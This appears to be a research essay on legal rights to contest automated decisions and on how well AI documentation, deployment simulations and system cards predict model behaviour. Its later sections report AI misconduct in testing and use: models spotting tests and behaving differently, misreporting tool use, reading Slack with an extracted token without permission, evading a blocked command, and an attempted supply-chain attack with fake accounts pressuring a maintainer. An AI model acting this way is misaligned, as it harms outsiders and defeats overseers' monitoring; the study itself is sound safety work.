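According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably already have legal rights to this evidence. The main source is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person consents or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, "express his or her point of view" and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, as it often would for a benefits agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

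The word "solely" leaves out many systems, because an agency can say that an investigator makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A claimant whose payments stop before any investigator has looked at her case could make a similar argument.

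Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell pointed out in 2017 that the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but no clear right to the information they need to do so. Articles 13 to 15 require organizations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, but don't require that information to be enough to contest one. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble. Wachter and her co-authors suggested telling people which changes to their data would have produced a different result.

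The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

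The court linked this explanation to the right to contest, which helps the claimant considerably. But it also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by saying how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, such an explanation can't show that a decision was wrong unless the person also knows that her recorded data is incorrect. A company could therefore comply with the ruling and still leave her without sufficient grounds to contest the decision.

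Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who gets essential public benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives her no right to have the decision reversed.

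It is uncertain whether she can use this right today. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum. A few days earlier, the European Union had amended it to postpone the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until December 2, 2027. The amendments don't mention Article 86, so the right to an explanation is formally in force, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category don't yet apply. The postponed duties include telling people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and a person who doesn't know that is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

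If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will generally cover it only after its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For now, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a challenge, but that may change too. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in mid-August that a separate bill to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

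### Idaho's secret formula

Two of the cases that Raji and colleagues classed as engineering failures show how these steps work in practice. The first concerns Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. Idaho's health department used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, it cut some of these budgets sharply. Its letters did not properly explain why, and when the recipients' lawyers asked for the formula, the department called it a trade secret.

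The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew into a class action for about 4,000 people. The court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which let the plaintiffs' experts examine how the state had built it. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense, and had built the formula to predict people's needs from the rest. In March 2016, federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to due process.

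A hearing about one person's budget probably would not have uncovered this, because her own records might have been accurate while the fault lay in other people's. The plaintiffs won the case with information about how the state had made the formula, which is roughly what belongs under collection and cleaning in a datasheet. If the state had published a datasheet at the start, an adviser might have spotted the missing two-thirds in an afternoon. Instead, the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit, expert witnesses and four years.

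A state with something to hide might have left that answer vague. The court order mattered because it gave the experts the underlying material, which they could check themselves.

### The English-test cases

In February 2014 a BBC program showed that people in Britain were paying stand-ins to take an English test required for student visas. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that ran the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in recordings from different candidates. Two people then listened to each possible match. Of about 58,000 tests taken in Britain between 2011 and 2014, ETS declared more than 33,000 invalid and about 22,000 more questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, then canceled or refused visas on a large scale.

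Many students could appeal only after leaving the country, until the Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that this was not an adequate remedy for people who needed to give evidence in person. The accusation was based on a match in a database, and a student who had taken the test honestly might have only her own account and her spoken English to answer it with. Some students obtained the recording that ETS held under their name and heard somebody else's voice, which could mean either that ETS had mixed up the files or that the student had sent a stand-in.

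Britain's National Audit Office reported that about 12,500 people had appealed by the spring of 2019 and 3,600 (29%) had won. That percentage does not measure the software's error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those accused, and a judge could allow an appeal on human rights grounds without finding that the student was honest. The auditors criticized the Home Office for not doing enough to protect people it might have wrongly accused.

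In these cases the figures for the whole group mostly helped the government. Peter French, an expert in voice analysis, estimated that well under 1% of matches were false after listeners had checked them, provided that the error rate from an earlier pilot on a different ETS test also applied to this one. In 2016 a tribunal found many weaknesses in the Home Office's evidence but thought it just sufficient to require an answer from the student. In 2022 another panel, after hearing more evidence, called it amply sufficient. These findings cast some doubt on Raji and colleagues' classification, which implies that the detection system failed as a whole. Yet if only 1% of the 33,000 matches were wrong, more than 300 innocent people faced the loss of their visas, and the low error rate made it harder for each of them to convince a judge.

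### Group figures and individual cases

The objection to relying on model cards here is that documents about whole populations seldom decide an individual case. The English-test appeals support this fairly well. A student needed evidence about her own recording and her own ability, which no published error rate could provide. Similarly, once an investigator produces, say, a payslip from a job that the claimant in group B never declared, the 87% figure hardly matters.

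The group figure matters a good deal, though, if the agency has no evidence except the flag. Only 18 of the 138 people flagged in group B committed fraud, so a flag alone makes it about 13% likely that a given person did. That is far below the 50% the agency must exceed if it has to show that fraud is more likely than not. She can then win her case by citing the group figure, without proving her innocence, but only if the agency bears the burden of proof and the reviewer is willing to hold it to that. Neither condition depends on the model card.

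The other reply is that people can challenge a system together. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as an example. They distinguish individual from collective action, and courts from other channels. A collective challenge naturally uses group results as evidence, because a person can rarely see discrimination from her own case. Several of the Australian submissions favored class actions for this reason, and because they are cheaper for each person than separate lawsuits. Regulators and newspapers can also use group results without waiting for a victim to come forward.

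The Idaho case supports this reply, although the decisive information came from a court order and not from anything the state had published. Striking down the formula for the whole group also did not establish how much care any one of the 4,000 people needed, and the state still had to set a budget for each of them.

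## What it takes for documentation to predict behavior

The people who challenged Idaho's formula found out what was wrong with it only after it had cut their budgets. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, is mainly about whether people can anticipate a system's failures, and secondarily about explaining them afterwards. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, an explanation might get the sender a refund, but a forecast would have let the company send the parcel by van.

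### A system and its predictor

The paper distinguishes the *base system, * which does the job, from a *predictor*, which estimates beforehand whether the job will go well. The predictor may be a person, another AI model, or the base system itself if it can report how confident it is. A table of test results in a model card can serve as a crude predictor, with the same forecast for every case in a group.

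The predictor estimates *p̂*(*V* = 1 | *i*, *s*, *u*), the probability that system *s* will produce a valid result on task *i* for user *u*. *V* is 1 if the result is valid (for example, correct or safe) and 0 if it isn't. This doesn't require predicting everything the system will do. A passenger who wants to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely doesn't need a forecast of every turn.

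One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)². A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so confident mistakes are expensive. The paper defines a system's unpredictability, *Q*, as the lowest average score that any predictor in a chosen family *F* can reach:

*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F* of the average of (*p̂* − *v*)²

Here *v* is the actual outcome, and *F* might contain every simple formula that uses one fact about each trip. So predictability depends on the available methods and budget, and a system can become more predictable because somebody finds a better method. Some error may remain whatever the method. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected squared error is still 0.21.

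The paper's main example is a set of six self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. System A does badly on winding roads and system B in fog. The failures of C and D depend on both conditions together, while those of E and F have no obvious relation to either.

To simplify, suppose each trip either succeeds or fails. A forecaster who knows only the average will predict 0.625 every time and score 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or 0.234. If system A fails on exactly the most winding three-eighths of trips, a forecaster with a map scores 0. Real patterns are rarely that clean. A system that succeeded on 90% of the gentler trips and 17% of the winding ones would also average 62.5%, and the forecaster with the map would score about 0.108. The map doesn't help with E and F, so the score stays near 0.234 unless somebody finds a pattern in something other than the road and the weather.

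An advertisement that gave only the average would be the same for all six systems. A disaggregated evaluation would show A's weakness on winding roads if the developer had thought to include them as a factor.

Predictability is not enough on its own, since a car that never arrives is perfectly predictable. The paper defines a *validity envelope* as the largest set of conditions in which the system succeeds often enough and forecasts of its success are accurate enough. System A has a wide envelope, and its passengers can stay inside it by avoiding mountains. Officials can also act on an envelope. If the vendor of the fraud software could show that it works for claimants with a full year of records and is erratic for everyone else, the agency could send everyone else straight to an investigator.

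### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

The conditions that matter for a general-purpose language model are much harder to list in advance than winding roads or fog. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains this difficulty by describing four features of such models, only the first of which makes prediction easier.

A model's overall performance, measured by its average error on a broad collection of text (its loss), improves smoothly as its developer adds computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). But specific abilities can appear abruptly during this improvement. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. People can also type in anything, so nobody may know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. The outputs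 are just as open-ended, and are hard to predict even for a given input.

Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an ability that appeared abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. Someone extrapolating from the small versions would have wrongly predicted that the largest couldn't add three-digit numbers.

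Researchers have since argued about whether such jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarizes the main objection, made by Rylan Schaeffer and others in 2023, that the jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit sum right independently. At 20% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 0.8% of the time. At 43% the figure is 8%, and at 93% it is 80%. The whole-answer scores look like GPT-3's, but a forecaster who tracked single digits would have anticipated the ability.

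The objection helps only in part. An accountant needs the whole sum to be correct, so the practical effect is still sudden however researchers score it. And a better measure doesn't always produce a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small differences in method also affected the results. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved steadily with lower loss while another group's did not. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that better measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. More encouragingly, it also reports that a model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities as long as the training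 data stays the same.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when particular abilities would appear in individual training runs, with margins of error. The models were small, and the method works only when researchers have already identified the ability and know of an internal change that precedes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the sudden appearance of abilities is, and can't yet tell whether new methods will make it easier to forecast.

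This dispute is about models that nobody has trained yet, so for readers of a model's documentation it matters less than it may seem. Once a model exists, its developer can test whether it can add. Open-ended inputs are the more lasting problem. AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, was meant for fantasy stories, but players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. A model card for the game could have reported excellent results on fantasy stories without covering any other topic.

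### What a clean test record rules out

Developers often report that a model passed every test of a certain kind. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in 10,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.03%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so 0.03% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

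An upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses, though the true number might be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure. Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on their severity, since most people could tolerate that many clumsy translations but not that many working recipes for a nerve agent.

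The limit also depends on assumptions that "no failures observed" leaves out. If the 10,000 trials are 100 questions in 100 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 questions in English and finds no failures. After release, 1% of questions arrive in Welsh, and the model fails on a tenth of those. Over 100 million uses, that is 100,000 failures, or 0.1%, more than three times the upper limit calculated from the tests. The test may have been accurate for English, but running another million English tests would lower the calculated limit without making the forecast more accurate. If the developer had drawn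 its 10,000 questions from actual use, about 100 would have been in Welsh, and the model would have failed on about ten of them.

A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behavior into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. A developer can't assume that good behavior in such tests will continue in real use, a problem that recurs in the safety tests that frontier developers publish.

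### Predicting success on a single task

Much of the research on better forecasts tries to predict which tasks a model will get right. People are poor at this. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people predicting GPT-4's performance did only marginally better than random guessing.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a tool that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, in a way a reader can follow. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other minds, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers ran 15 models on the questions. They used the results to estimate each model's abilities,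 which can be compared with the demands of a question. A model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a question that demands 4, and the reader can see which ability it lacks.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings and a measure of how easy it is to guess the answer. They compared it with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. The table gives each one's average AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the AI model's average accuracy for every question.

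| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last column is the most relevant to documentation, because it shows results on whole benchmarks (published sets of test questions) that the researchers held back while training the predictors. All three predictors got worse, and the one based on words did no better than chance. The one based on ratings held up best, and its probabilities stayed fairly accurate, differing from the results by about 4 percentage points on average. But the decline was steepest for models that reason step by step, which developers now mostly build. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The method also predicts only *success*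 at answering questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety, but a model may be able to correctly answer a question it ought to refuse.

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for predictors. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple predictors, making 492 pairs, and didn't let the predictors see the models' answers. Most pairs did about as well as chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. These results look worse than Zhou and colleagues', but the two sets of questions differ, and failures are probably easier to predict when a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones.

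PredictaBoard's more useful measure is the share of tasks on which a user could rely on the model. The user picks a tolerable error rate, and the predictor rejects the tasks it rates riskiest until the model's error rate on the rest is no higher than that. If a hospital tolerates 5% errors, and the model makes 15 errors on the 300 questions out of 1,000 that the predictor rates safest, the hospital can use the model on 30% of its questions. In the experiments, this share was respectable at a tolerance of 20%, dropped sharply at 10%, and was close to zero for every pair of model and predictor at tolerances below 5%. It was even smaller on questions from a second benchmark. Like the ability scales, PredictaBoard has so far measured success on tasks, though Pacchiardi and colleagues also intend the framework for safety tests.

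### Forecasting rare failures

Predicting *harm* is harder, because the worst failures may never occur during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how often a prompt would produce a dangerous answer if sent repeatedly, which makes it possible to learn from tests that the model passes. One prompt may produce a dangerous answer once in a million attempts and another once in a thousand, and the difference is informative even if neither has produced one yet.

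The researchers then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test set. In their model, the logarithm of the top probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of drawing out the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters. The next two steps give exponents of 2.25 and about 1.7, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should draw out the behavior about once in 180 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 49. Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing out the behavior, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

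Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two older Claude models and their base versions. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but tests that found no failures would not, on their own, have provided an estimate.

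The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that the forecast can be badly wrong even when this assumption holds. A small test set may miss a rare kind of prompt that appears among the far more numerous real prompts, and the line through the test results then describes only the common kinds. They randomly split real user prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for real use. From the small set they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They also argue more generally that if a model's behavior on common inputs contains little information about its behavior on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rest.

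Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training they repeatedly forecast its worst failures from a small sample, compare the forecast with a much larger sample, and adjust the model to shrink the error. A safeguard discourages the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with hidden traps, the method cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 60 and 14. The gain on the toxic prompts was smaller. The method is attractive for documentation because a developer could build a model whose safety tests better predict its behavior. But the larger sample still has to contain the rare kind of prompt, so somebody must have collected such prompts already.

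Other recent methods measure rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly bad result, and a tenth of prompts like those produce a worse one, the worse result has a probability of 1 in 100. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often 12 models produce wastefully long answers and how often ten of those models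 repeat themselves endlessly.

They use artificial strings generated by a formula as prompts, and they caution readers not to treat the probabilities as rates in actual use. A related benchmark, *PosteriorBench* (2026), tests methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen bad behavior. In its tests, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline. All of this work predicts kinds of harm that somebody has already named, rather than looking for novel behavior.

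### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the tests resemble actual use as closely as possible. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of replies that graders marked as bad was the forecast for the new model. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the two shares. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced in June that the company had begun using the method in its safety reviews.

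The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's standard test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right (54%).

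Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content, and they show how little a clean test result can reveal about real use. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe on the test. In real use, the unsafe rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4, which would be 4,600 unsafe replies in 100 million. The simulation predicted a rise, but only to 1.3 per 100,000.

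The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior called calculator hacking. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers might be able to fix.

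A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Its advantage was in the categories whose rates changed noticeably, where it was more accurate in 8 out of 11. Readers most need to know about those categories, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the method afterwards and revised the forecasts before looking at the results, so the published figures are blind but not strictly advance predictions.

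The method can also find some novel behavior, because an automated audit checks the simulated replies for problems that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an audit would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one fairly common behavior.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real replies found none. The reasoning extends the calculation for clean tests. A behavior that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviors, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. But this assumes that the audit detects every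 new behavior that occurs ten times or more, and the researchers have little evidence about how reliably it does so. Even if it detects them all, a new kind of misbehavior just below the limit could occur more than 2,800 times in 100 million replies.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. That is weak, but it gives independent researchers some way to check a developer's figures.

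Agents that act on a computer are harder to simulate, since the new model may try to open a file or send a message that the old one didn't. Letting it do so on live systems could cause the damage being forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model, with access to the original code and records of past sessions, generate the computer's responses. A third model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

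The forecasts still depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one. Rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in use than between a model and its successor, so a figure that was accurate at release may not stay accurate. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't show up in a simulation of 1 million. And if a developer gives a model a new ability, such as making payments, old conversations may contain nothing like the situations it will then face. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide no evidence that the method can handle such a change.

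## Frontier system cards as predictions

OpenAI also used the replay method on coding agents when preparing GPT-6 Astra's system card. In the card's overview, OpenAI claims that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. To judge what that claim predicts, a reader has to trace it back to the tests and forward to the release decision.

### One claim in the GPT-6 Astra card

The main test used past tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra and Sol each wrote a new ending to 54,218 of these tasks, while another language model simulated the computer and could run code in a copy of the original workspace. A monitor then graded each ending for misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that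 are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. Neither received a level 4 flag. The counts are small, but by a rough calculation the true reduction is between 30% and 70%, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. In one flagged case, an employee had asked why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking permission.

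OpenAI calls the simulation an additional signal about risk inside the company and warns that it does not directly measure safety outside, where people use the model differently. But later in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. It answers that worry by citing the alignment tests, which "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public", so a result from employees' coding tasks helps justify a release to everyone.

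Other tests also support this claim. In one, after a second model blocked a risky command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase. When OpenAI added the default user instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra still did better, but by much less, and the second pair of figures is the better guide to the finished product.

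### Which sentences could prove wrong

Most sentences in the alignment section describe the past. The monitor may have misgraded some of the 54,218 tasks, but nothing Astra does after release can refute the count of 34. Similarly, a successful attack after release would not refute OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5.6 card that in testing its models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Anyone who relies on that statement is treating it as a forecast, but if the forecast failed, OpenAI could answer that it had only described the tests.

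The claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" goes beyond the tests, but it doesn't specify a setting or a measure. If Astra turned out worse at something, OpenAI could reply that it was still better overall. A prediction that could clearly fail would be that the monitor will flag about 63 of every 100,000 Codex tasks at level 3 or above in Astra's first month of internal use. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, so it should be able to check this. None of the six entries in the card's change log up to September 29 mentions such a check.

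OpenAI makes a firmer forecast in the section on monitoring, where it expects that many highly destructive actions would look suspicious enough for a monitor to flag them without seeing the model's reasoning. A few destructive actions that such a monitor missed would be strong evidence against this forecast.

### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British regulators require one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The writer starts with the conclusion, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Where evidence is missing, the writer has to state an assumption, which critics can then challenge. System cards mostly start with the tests, and readers have to work out how the results support the conclusion.

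Suppose OpenAI wanted to conclude that, in public use, Astra will take level 3 actions in no more than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks. This limit is hypothetical, but a safety case needs a limit of this kind. The Codex simulation would support the conclusion only if several assumptions held.

| Assumption | Evidence in the Astra card | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The public's tasks resemble those of OpenAI's employees | None, and OpenAI warns that they differ | A replay of outside users' coding tasks |
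| The simulated computer behaves like a real one | A judge comparing real and simulated sessions took the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell) | A comparison with Astra's later behavior on real systems |
| The model acts the same when it suspects a test | Astra's reasoning showed suspicion in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%; without the tasks where either did, the reduction was 57% | A way to detect suspicion that the model does not write down |
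| The monitor catches severe actions equally well in both models | Examples of actions it caught | The share it missed, for each model |
| A rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable | None, since a comparison with Sol cannot show this | A reason for the limit |

Research on earlier models gives some support to the second assumption. Williams and colleagues ran a similar simulation on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on tasks from its own period of use, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. Their forecasts for ChatGPT were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If the Astra figure were off by up to a factor of five in either direction, the true rate would be between 13 and 315 per 100,000 tasks, a range that includes the invented limit of 100. The comparison between Astra and Sol is probably more reliable than either rate, because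 an unrealistic simulation may distort both models' results in the same direction.

The fourth assumption matters more than it may seem, because OpenAI judged misbehavior in this test from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the improvement would almost disappear. Such a large difference in detection is hard to believe for conspicuous acts like deleting data, but easier to believe for a misleading report on finished work, which may look like an honest mistake.

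A safety case can be wrong, but it shows which conclusions depend on which others. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. This argument is reasonable as long as the judgment about Fable 5 was right, but that judgment began to look doubtful four days later.

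### A situation the tests had not covered

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with more safeguards. When Anthropic released them in June, it said Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Anthropic (2026) put the alignment risk at "low" in the system card's summary and "very low" in the body. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low".

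Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring Mythos 5's hacking skill. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

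Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that others rely on. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

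*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a fluke with 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, the model had already failed several times and could reach what looked like the open internet. The researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
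|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anyone who had read "similar to Opus 4.8" as a forecast for this situation would have been badly wrong. The test may overstate the difference between the models. Opus 4.8 ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher, and the institute designed the test around something Mythos 5 had done, which was likely to make that model look bad. But these factors probably don't explain the whole gap between 60% and 8%. Anthropic's claim may still have been accurate as an average over many situations. An average can hide large differences between conditions, as Mitchell and colleagues found with error rates, but here nobody knew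 beforehand which condition to report separately.

The predictions in the two OpenAI cards had mixed success. OpenAI had said before release that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, and the results of this test are consistent with that. It had also said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but Astra did worse in this test, by 32% to 7%. That result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated.

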